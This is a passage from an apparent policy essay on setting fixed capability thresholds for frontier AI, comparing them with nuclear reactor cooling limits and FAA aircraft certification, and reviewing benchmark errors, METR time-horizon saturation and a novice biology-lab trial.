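Suppose a realistic calculation gives a peak of 1,800°F, with a standard deviation of 200°F. If the errors are normally distributed, the 95th percentile is about 2,130°F (1,800 + 1.645 × 200), and the plant passes. With a standard deviation of 300°F, the 95th percentile is about 2,290°F, and the plant fails. An operator can therefore gain by paying for better data, just as the imaginary AI developer could gain by running more tasks under the strict rule.

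The NRC kept the threshold the same but changed how operators compared their results with it. This still loosened the requirement, because some plants could now run at higher power, with about 5% given as a typical increase. One commenter argued that the change was illegal because its only purpose was to save money, and that there was nothing wrong with large margins. The NRC replied that margins compensate for uncertainty and can shrink as research reduces that uncertainty, but conceded that cost may have been one factor.

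The NRC had the stronger case. It could point to experiments done since 1974, and it had published its proposal 18 months before the final rule. But the public comments were a weak check, since nearly all the general ones came from the industry and supported the change. An anonymous insider wrote that experts would be afraid to object in public. The NRC dismissed the claim because the writer gave no specifics.

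A regulator that lets companies improve their calculations needs to know when those calculations change. Operators must report within 30 days any change or error that moves the calculated peak temperature by more than 50°F in either direction. They add up the sizes of smaller changes, so a rise of 40°F and a fall of 35°F count as 75°F. Some commenters wanted to report only errors that made a plant look safer than it was. The NRC refused because a large error in either direction raises doubts about the whole model. AI developers could adopt a similar rule for changes to a harness or grader that move a score by more than a few points.

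The reporting limit had little scientific basis. The NRC called the justification for the limit "largely judgmental", and the previous definition of a significant change was 20°F.

When the NRC considered relaxing the 102% assumption, which also dates from 1974, it found that the original record did not seem to explain why the extra margin was 2%. It had to ask the public what the margin might have covered besides errors in measuring power, according to a passage quoted in *Comments on Proposed Rulemaking on Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models* from NEI, the industry's trade association. The NRC's *Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models* (2000) still allowed a smaller margin. A developer that sets its trigger at 50% should record why, so that anyone who later considers moving it knows what they would give up.

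Formal amendment protects a limit from convenient changes, but it can also be too slow when the limit turns out to be lax. After researchers found that cladding can become brittle in ways the 1974 criteria did not take into account, the NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014) proposed new criteria. Twelve years later, the rule still has the old limits, and its last amendment was in 2007. In 2025, the NRC also turned down a petition to drop the temperature and oxidation limits altogether.

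### The criteria in Vogtle's licence

Under the older American system, a company got a permit to build a reactor and then applied separately for a licence to run it. It could spend billions of dollars before learning whether the regulator would accept the finished plant. A combined licence, under Part 52 of the NRC's rules, covers both stages. It lists the inspections, tests and analyses the company must carry out during construction, and the acceptance criteria the results must meet. The industry calls these ITAAC.

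Vogtle Unit 3, in Georgia, was the first American reactor to go through the whole process. Its operator, Southern Nuclear, applied in March 2008, and the NRC took just under 48 months to decide, according to POWER's *Vogtle 3 Gets NRC’s Approval to Begin Operation in Significant Regulatory Milestone*. Most of a plant's ITAAC come from the certified reactor design, and the rest concern the site, according to World Nuclear News' *First new Vogtle unit closing in on October fuel load*. A typical item might list a commitment that a set of pipes will hold pressure, the pressure test required and the result that counts as success.

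Southern Nuclear did the tests and notified the NRC as it completed each item. The NRC reviewed the notices and inspected some of the work itself. In 2021, its inspectors found that workers had installed electrical cables for safety equipment too close to other cables, and Southern Nuclear had to correct this before it could finish. In a February 2022 notice about completed items, the NRC (2022) said it would decide whether to withdraw its approval of an item if new information suggested that the approval had been wrong.

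On 29 July 2022, the company reported that it had met all 398 criteria (Georgia Power, *All ITAACs have been submitted for Vogtle Unit 3*, 2022). The NRC received the formal letter the same day (NRC, *10 CFR 52.103(g) Basis Document Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 3*, 2022). In the letter, Jamie Coleman, Southern Nuclear's regulatory affairs director, confirmed that the company knew of no problem it had not reported and that the evidence for each criterion was available for inspection at the site.

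Five days later, the NRC issued its *Finding That All Acceptance Criteria Are Met* (2022), which Southern Nuclear needed before it could load fuel. The NRC could act this quickly because it had been checking items for years. It based the finding mainly on the company's notices and its own inspections, according to the NRC (2022) announcement, so the finding depended heavily on tests the company had run.

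The list of ITAAC changed while Southern Nuclear was building the plant. The licence originally had more than 800 for the unit, and the NRC approved amendments that merged many overlapping ones. To change even one, the company needed both a licence amendment and an exemption from the certified design. It could request an easier criterion, but the NRC had to approve it, and each request left a public record.

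The drawback of this protection was extra paperwork. The NRC now thinks that some of the changes it had to review at Vogtle may not have mattered for safety, and that the separate exemption added no assurance. Unit 3 entered service in July 2023, about seven years late, though the bankruptcy of the reactor's designer and construction problems probably explain far more of the delay than the paperwork.

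Meeting the 398 criteria showed that Southern Nuclear had built the plant it had promised. The NRC had examined whether that plant would be safe earlier, when it certified the design and issued the licence. AI developers have no certified design to check a new model against, so they have to use their tests to judge both whether the model is what they meant to build and whether it is safe.

### The American overhaul of 2025 and 2026

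In May 2025, President Trump ordered a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations. The largest result so far is a rule the NRC proposed in July 2026, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. The NRC's chairman hoped the commission would review a final version around the end of 2026 or early 2027, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

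| Subject | Current rule | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Changing an ITAAC | Licence amendment and exemption | Licence amendment only |
| Departing from a certified design description | Exemption | No approval needed if the change meets set conditions |
| Using different acceptance criteria | Usually an exemption | Applicants may propose alternatives based on risk or performance |

The NRC would still have to approve every change to an ITAAC, because a federal statute makes these criteria part of the licence. The third change goes furthest because it would let the company propose the standard for judging its own reactor, though the company would still have to persuade the NRC and keep adequate safety margins. Applicants also propose their own risk measures and targets under a newer, voluntary licensing route that the NRC approved in March 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Navigating Nuclear*).

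Other parts of the overhaul make criteria more exact. Draft guidance would sort the events that can start an accident by how often they are likely to happen:

- for events expected at least once in 10,000 years of running a reactor, companies would use the traditional pessimistic methods;
- for events expected between once in 10,000 and once in a million years, they could use realistic ones;
- for rarer events, they would usually not have to do an assessment at all.

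Companies would have to use the upper end of the uncertainty range for each event's frequency. If the best estimate for an event were once in 20,000 years but the data could not rule out once in 5,000, the event would be classed as frequent. Poor data would therefore count against the company, as it would under the strict rule for AI tests.

The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) broadly supports the proposal. In *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), the committee welcomed clear frequency limits but suggested adding limits on consequences, since risk depends on both. It also warned that removing detailed requirements could introduce new weaknesses, and that making such broad changes so quickly could leave some of them contradicting each other.

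The NRC has since moved to narrow the committee's role. Under a rule published in November 2026, the committee would review only what the law requires and would concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). It would also lose its power to recommend a new rule and get an answer within 90 days. The NRC has also been losing experienced staff. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that one of its commissioners told Congress in May that interns and fellows would replace some of its most senior people. This is a bad time to lose experts, because flexible criteria need more expert judgement from the regulator than a fixed limit does.

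ITAAC may also become less common. In May, the NRC (2026) proposed a quick way to license large numbers of very small reactors. It decided against using combined licences because of the ITAAC requirements.

### How regulators fix the rules for a new aircraft

A company that wants to sell a new type of airliner in the United States needs a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Under section 21.17 of the federal aviation regulations, the rules the aircraft must meet, called its certification basis, are normally those in force on the day the company applies, so neither the company nor the FAA can easily change the standard once test results come in.

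An application for a large airliner is valid for five years, unless the company shows at the start that it needs longer. If the company misses the deadline, it can ask for an extension, but it must then meet the rules in force on a later date of its choice, no more than five years before the FAA issues the certificate. A company that applied in January 2020 and expected its certificate in June 2027 would have to meet the rules of June 2022 or later. This gives the company a stable target while offering the public some protection against new aircraft built to old standards.

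The FAA has three main tools for design features that the rules do not cover. When the existing rules are inadequate for a novel feature, it writes special conditions, which have the force of a rule for that aircraft and are normally open to public comment. If a design does not meet the letter of a rule but compensates in another way, the FAA can make a finding of equivalent safety. Its staff also use issue papers to record disputed questions, the positions of the FAA and the company, and the resolution.

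The Boeing 787 shows how this can go wrong when the technology is new. In 2007, the FAA wrote special conditions for its lithium-ion batteries, requiring a design that prevented uncontrolled rises in temperature. Boeing calculated that a battery would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013, two batteries failed within two weeks, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours in total. If Boeing's figure had been right, the chance of two or more failures by then would have been about one in 20,000.

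The FAA grounded the aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found that Boeing had not designed for the worst effects of a short circuit inside a battery cell and that the FAA had not noticed. The special condition set the right requirement, but Boeing and the FAA did not know enough about the batteries to tell whether the design met it.

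### Severity and permitted probability

Section 25.1309 of the regulations requires failures in an aircraft's systems to be less likely the more harm they could do. The rule uses phrases such as "extremely improbable", and FAA guidance gives the corresponding probabilities.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly some injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
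| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The FAA also does not allow any single failure to be catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

The figure of one in a billion came from accident records. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused roughly a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft might have about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the total equally among them, which allowed each failure once per billion flight hours. Few risk thresholds have a derivation this easy to follow. Regulators started from a risk that the public already lived with, and they had decades of flights to measure it.

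Engineers cannot confirm a rate of one failure in a billion hours by flying the aircraft, because that would take about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Instead, they measure how often individual parts fail and calculate how the failures combine. If two sensors each fail independently once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if 1% of failures affect both sensors at once, for example because of ice, the rate rises to once in 10 million hours. The calculation is therefore accurate only if the engineers understand how the parts depend on each other.

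The FAA updated section 25.1309 in August 2024, partly to deal more consistently with failures that can stay hidden until something else breaks. The update kept the link between severity and probability.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019. The accidents killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor caused a flight-control function called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it.

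Boeing added MCAS because the aircraft's larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how the plane handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). MCAS moves part of the tail to lower the nose. It originally worked only at high speed, and Boeing assessed the hazard on that basis. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended it to low speeds.

| | Early version | Version from 2016 |
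|---|---|---|
| When it could operate | High speed | High and low speed |
| What triggered it | A high angle of attack together with a high load on the aircraft | A high angle of attack alone |
| Largest movement of the tail each time | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", and kept that rating for the more powerful version. Indonesia's accident investigators explained in their 2019 report that a "major" rating did not require the more detailed failure analyses required for a "hazardous" or "catastrophic" one. The rating also allowed MCAS to depend on one sensor at a time. If Boeing had rated the failure as catastrophic, the ban on single failures would have ruled out that design.

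The rating depended on pilots recognising the problem and responding within seconds. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by making the tail move, but without simulating the sensor fault that would cause the movement. In the accidents, the faulty sensor also set off several other warnings, which made it harder for the crews to work out what was wrong. A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulation and had described the result as catastrophic.

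The FAA did not catch the mistake. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not submitted certification documents detailing the 2016 change. FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers said they did not. The FAA had also delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. An international panel of regulators found that the documents Boeing submitted contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function.

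The criterion of one in a billion was therefore fixed in advance, and nobody relaxed it for the 737 MAX. Boeing applied a weaker criterion because it underestimated the severity of the failure, and did not properly redo the assessment after changing the function. An AI developer could repeat this mistake by testing a model, adding new tools or memory, and continuing to rely on the first result.

Fixing the rules by date also did little to help, because the 737 MAX was legally a new version of an aircraft first certified in 1967. A company that modifies an old design must generally meet current rules for the parts it changes, but it can ask for exceptions where compliance would be impractical. Boeing obtained an exception to a modern rule on cockpit warnings after estimating that compliance would cost more than $10 billion. The exception was lawful and documented, but it left the 737 MAX with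 an older warning system than the rules required for a new design.

After the 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, Congress required companies to disclose more about safety-critical systems and to use realistic assumptions about how pilots respond. It also barred the FAA from certifying airliners without modern cockpit warnings after December 2022. That deadline would have blocked two more versions of the 737 MAX that had not yet been certified. Congress lifted it for them the same month it arrived, in exchange for some safety improvements.

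The FAA had no fixed rule that would have grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after its first crash. In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency had already told airlines to remind pilots how to respond, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, which was still unfinished when a second one crashed in March 2019.

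### The conditions that made fixed criteria workable

The commission could set the 2,200°F limit in advance because zirconium reacts with steam the same way in a reactor as in a laboratory furnace. Researchers could heat cladding, measure how brittle it became and apply the result to every plant that used the same metal. No known law relates an AI model's score on simulated networks to the damage attackers could do with the model.

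The acceptance criteria depended on experience as much as physics. The FAA could work back from the accident rate of existing airliners, and the NRC could refine its calculations through years of experiments. The 787's batteries show how wrong a probability estimate can be without such experience. The NRC's advisory committee points out that the existing rules reflect the weaknesses of large water-cooled plants, so meeting them may not be enough for a new kind of reactor with a different coolant and little operating history. Frontier AI models are closer to those new reactors than to large water-cooled plants such as Vogtle, since developers replace them within months and each new model may have abilities that the last one lacked.

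An outside authority also had the power to refuse approval. Southern Nuclear could not load fuel until the NRC agreed that it had met the criteria, while most AI developers can still release a model on their own judgement. The FAA had the same power over the 737 MAX but could not use it well without an accurate account of MCAS. An authority needs to be told about changes made after the first assessment, so the NRC's 50°F reporting rule is at least as important as the 2,200°F limit.

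In 1988 the NRC used its formal amendment process to correct excessive caution without giving each operator a say over its own limit. The process was slow, and the cladding proposal of 2014 shows how long a known gap can last. AI models change far too quickly for that pace, though it may suit a reactor that runs for 60 years.

Even with these conditions in place, the criteria did not protect against accidents that regulators had not focused on. The cooling rules dealt mainly with the sudden break of a large pipe. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a valve stuck open and let water escape slowly. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misread the situation and turned it down, and about half the core melted.

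The operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots of the 737 MAX both faced confusing signals and did not respond as the designers had assumed. Engineers had measured the hardware much more carefully than they had measured how people would respond to it. Criteria for dangerous AI abilities depend even more on assumptions about people, since the harm comes from what attackers do with a model.

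## Whether AI risk science can support fixed thresholds

Sceptics doubt that anyone knows enough about AI to set a limit as firm as the one for reactor fuel. Their argument has three steps:

1. A fixed threshold is useful only if a test measures the dangerous ability accurately, if people know how much harm goes with a given score, and if both still hold for the next generation of models.
2. AI science cannot reliably provide any of these.
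3. Any threshold that a developer fixes today will therefore be arbitrary.

In its first year, AISI held part of this view. It thought the science was "too nascent" for outside evaluations to certify a model as safe. Anthropic, whose biology tests were inconclusive, has moved in the same direction. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic's old policy specified safeguards for two levels beyond its current models, but the February 2026 version specifies them only for the next level.

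### Errors in the tests

Test makers can badly underestimate how many of their tasks are faulty. The research organisation Epoch AI built FrontierMath from hundreds of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked. When it released the test, Epoch estimated that 7% of the problems had errors. In October 2025, it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% and used 10% as a conservative figure, according to its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that in June 2026 it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the set.

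Scores were off by less than 42 points, since models would have failed many of the faulty problems anyway. But a developer that had set its safety margin to allow for 10% faulty tasks would have covered less than a quarter of the actual number.

Errors in coding tests bear more directly on thresholds, because OpenAI uses such tests to track abilities under its safety framework. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems, each checked by three experts before OpenAI published the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) re-examined 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve. It found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), or 16% of the full set, and reported that leading models' training data had included some of the problems and solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered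 almost impossible.

Tests that reject correct answers make a model look less capable and leaked answers make it look more capable, and nobody knows how far these errors cancel out. OpenAI audited only problems that a model tended to fail, so it would have missed most of the tests that accept wrong answers.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation later the same year. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, some because their tests are too strict and others because their tests are too lax. By then the best score had reached 80.3%. A model that solved every sound task would score about 70%, so it would need about ten more percentage points from broken tasks to match that score.

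None of these tests measures a weapons-related ability. Developers have good reason to keep weapons-test questions private, so outsiders can seldom check them for errors. Averaging several tests is not a safe remedy either. Gringras estimated the reliability of a combined score from his four safety benchmarks at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, but with an interval from 0 to 0.88. He advises against basing a release decision on a single combined score.

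### Tests that models outgrow

A test can also stop being useful because models improve too quickly. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. At a steady pace, the leading models would have passed a 50% trigger in less than four months, which is shorter than the average time between Anthropic's revisions of its policy.

METR's measure of time horizon has nearly reached its ceiling. In January, METR (2026) wrote that even its enlarged task set had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do, and its progress report for February 2026 called the set "nearly saturated". The set has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, according to METR's March 2026 analysis of its modelling assumptions. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

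Near the ceiling, the result depends heavily on a few long tasks and on the curve that METR fits to the data. For recent models, other reasonable curves would lower the time horizon by up to 35% and raise the stricter 80% version, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, by up to 100%. METR's David Rein described the measurement as "extremely noisy." The newsletter Understanding AI reported that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

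If a developer had set its threshold at 40 hours, a working week, Opus 4.6 could have been far below or well above it. Under the strict rule, the model would not pass, because the upper end of the interval is above 40 hours. The developer would get a usable result despite the poor measure, but every stronger model would also fail, however harmless, until someone built longer tasks.

### A trial of novices in a laboratory

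Even an accurate test of a model's knowledge may reveal little about the harm the model could cause. Leading models have beaten experts on written tests of virology and laboratory protocols. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models help beginners do hands-on laboratory work.

The team recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers off. The team preregistered the trial, and the people who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

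Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without AI (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome. The AI group had a higher success rate in cell culture (68.8% versus 55.3%), though this difference could be due to chance. It also got further through the procedures, with a higher share of participants completing 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In an analysis added later, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 (a reduction of about a quarter) to 2.62.

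The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks, because far fewer people succeeded than the team had planned for. A developer therefore could not treat the lack of a significant difference as evidence of safety.

The verdict depends on which threshold the developer had chosen. The table shows the verdict based on the best estimate, then the verdict under the strict rule, which requires the whole interval to lie below the threshold.

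| Threshold | Result | By the best estimate | By the strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the core tasks rises by 10 percentage points | −1.4 points (about −10 to +7) | Cleared | Cleared |
| Success in cell culture rises by 10 percentage points | +13.5 points | Not cleared | Not cleared |
| Success on a typical task rises by a quarter | 1.42 times (0.74 to 2.62) | Not cleared | Not cleared |
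| Success on a typical task doubles | The same | Cleared | Not cleared |
| Success on a typical task triples | The same | Cleared | Cleared |

The last three rows apply different thresholds to the same interval. A developer that wanted to release its model could defend setting the threshold for serious help at a tripling, while a more cautious developer could defend a 25% increase. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the true effect has roughly a one-in-eight chance of being more than a doubling.

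The top row shows a problem with the trigger in the novice study described earlier. The developer set it at a gain of 10 percentage points, and 20 of the 100 unaided novices succeeded. If fewer than 7% succeed without help, a model can double the success rate and still add less than 7 points, too few to reach the trigger. The developer should therefore state in its plan the lowest baseline at which the trigger applies, and what it will do if the baseline is lower.

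These results are also out of date, since the models dated from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial as an estimate of the worst case. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse. However, the laboratory supplied equipment and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain.

### What a developer can fix before the numbers

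The sceptics are largely right about the evidence, but that is not a reason for developers to wait before committing themselves. Suppose the trial had been much larger and had given an interval from 1.3 to 1.5. The best estimate and the strict rule would then agree about both doubling and tripling, so it would hardly matter when the developer chose which to use. With the actual interval they disagree about doubling, so a developer that chooses after seeing the data can pick whichever gives the answer it prefers. The less precise the science, the more thresholds fall inside the interval, and the more a developer gains by choosing late.

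An early choice removes this bias but not the errors in the test. Before it trusts any particular score, though, a developer can settle several other things:

- the procedure, including who runs the test, which version of the model they use, and an audit of tasks that covers the model's successes as well as its failures;
- the margin, which should be wider for a new test than for one that outsiders have checked;
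- the default action, meaning what the developer will do if the test gives no clear answer.

The default action for unclear results matters most while the science is immature, because such results will be common. A developer using METR's measure could decide to count any time horizon above 16 hours as over the threshold until longer tasks exist, which would give the developer a reason to pay for building them.

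The developer must also be able to sustain the default response to an unclear result for a long time. A company can keep extra safeguards in place for many months on unclear evidence, as Anthropic did after releasing Opus 4, but it is unlikely to keep a model off the market for as long. The default should therefore usually be stronger safeguards, with a halt only if the developer cannot provide them.

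### Working back from an acceptable risk

A threshold is less arbitrary if the developer can explain where it came from. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung (2024) of GovAI suggest deriving capability thresholds from a risk threshold, as in the earlier biological-weapons example, by mapping how a model could cause harm. They recommend basing decisions mainly on capability thresholds, because capability tests are much less uncertain than risk estimates.

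Suppose the limit on the added risk of a mass-casualty attack is one in ten thousand per year. If ten novices a year seriously attempt an attack, each with a one-in-100,000 chance of success without AI, the yearly risk without AI is about one in ten thousand, and a model that doubles their chances reaches the limit. If a hundred novices try, a 10% increase in their chances is enough. If the trial's estimate of a 1.42-fold increase carried over to a whole attack, the added risk would be within the limit with ten attackers but about four times the limit with a hundred.

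Nobody knows how many people would try to use a model to cause harm. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which understand their models, and governments, which have intelligence about attackers. Koessler and her coauthors therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. A company might keep a capability threshold even if the risk estimate counts against it, provided the company has good reason to think the estimate is unreliable.

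That still allows the motivated reasoning that thresholds are meant to prevent. A company with a fixed risk limit can no longer decide afterwards that a high risk is acceptable, but it has more reason to produce a low estimate. The paper suggests having separate assessors each estimate one step of an attack. This prevents any single assessor from controlling the total, but a shared bias can still compound. If five assessors each underestimate the probability of their step by 20%, the combined estimate will be about a third of what it should be (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The paper also suggests that regulators check companies' estimates or make their own.

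Regulators in older industries do not agree on an acceptable risk either. According to a survey that the paper cites, the highest yearly probability they accept for an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. A limit can therefore be partly a convention and still be useful. But these regulators usually have far better data for judging whether a company has met the limit.

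### Whether provisional numbers do harm

A provisional number may become permanent, as nuclear limits from the 1970s have stayed in force despite newer research. AI companies have had the opposite problem of rewriting their thresholds every few months. The danger of a provisional number becoming permanent is therefore greater in law than in company policy, which is another reason to let a technical agency update the indicators.

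A more serious worry is that fixed thresholds could give false assurance. OpenAI called its coding benchmark "Verified" because experts had checked it, and for 18 months developers reported scores on it as a standard measure of progress. If a model had scored below a published limit on that benchmark, readers would probably have trusted the result more than a developer's vague statement that the model seemed safe.

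Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit finding come with the assumptions behind it and lapse automatically when one of them fails. This would also work for thresholds. A developer could state that its trigger lapses after a year, or earlier if an audit finds that more than 10% of the tasks are broken or if the best models score above 80%. The default action for an unclear result would then apply until the developer had a new trigger. Without this default, a developer would gain more freedom each time a trigger lapsed.

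As with perplexity, a provisional number does less harm when it triggers precautions than when it clears a model. A developer could therefore treat a failing result on a new, unaudited test as enough reason to take precautions, but require other evidence before accepting a pass.

Hong and colleagues conclude from their trial that biosecurity policy cannot rest on a fixed judgement about current models and has to adapt to new evidence. This is compatible with setting a threshold for one model at a time, because the developer would use what it learned from each test to set the threshold for the next model.

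### How to tell when the science is ready

Accurate forecasts of test results would be one sign of progress. Before each test, forecasters would register a range that they believe has a 90% chance of containing the score. If they understand the models, about nine in ten of these ranges will contain it. Twenty independent forecasts would be enough for a rough check. Well-calibrated forecasters would get at least 16 right about 96% of the time, while forecasters whose ranges are right only 60% of the time would do so about 5% of the time. The ranges also have to be narrow enough to use. A range of 0% to 100% is always right, but a developer with a safety margin of 15 points needs a range not much wider than 15 points.

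The biology trial suggests that forecasters are not yet accurate. In a companion study, subject experts and people with strong forecasting records predicted that 12% of the participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. Their predictions were too high by a factor of about two without AI and about five with it.

Forecasts are hard to score if the test changes. In October 2025, Epoch projected that a model would reach 70% on FrontierMath in the first half of 2026. Epoch released the corrected problems on 12 June, less than three weeks before that period ended, so anyone checking the projection has to specify which version of the test they are using.

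Agreement between independent assessors would be another sign that the science can support fixed thresholds. When OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, researchers working with AI agents marked 200 tasks as broken, while human engineers marked 249. The engineers agreed with the agents' description of the fault in 74% of cases. That is encouraging, but the engineers could read the automated analysis after forming their own view, which may have increased the agreement. A stricter check would be for two organisations to build separate tests of the same dangerous ability, run them on the same model without consulting each other, and compare the results.

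The most useful evidence would be a record showing that cheap tests predict the results of expensive ones. Researchers could repeat the laboratory trial with each generation of models to see whether scores on written virology tests rise along with performance in the laboratory. Developers could then set a trigger on the written test with some idea of what a score indicates about laboratory performance. Building this record would take years. During the eight weeks of this trial, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a newer model, and the team had to add both partway through.
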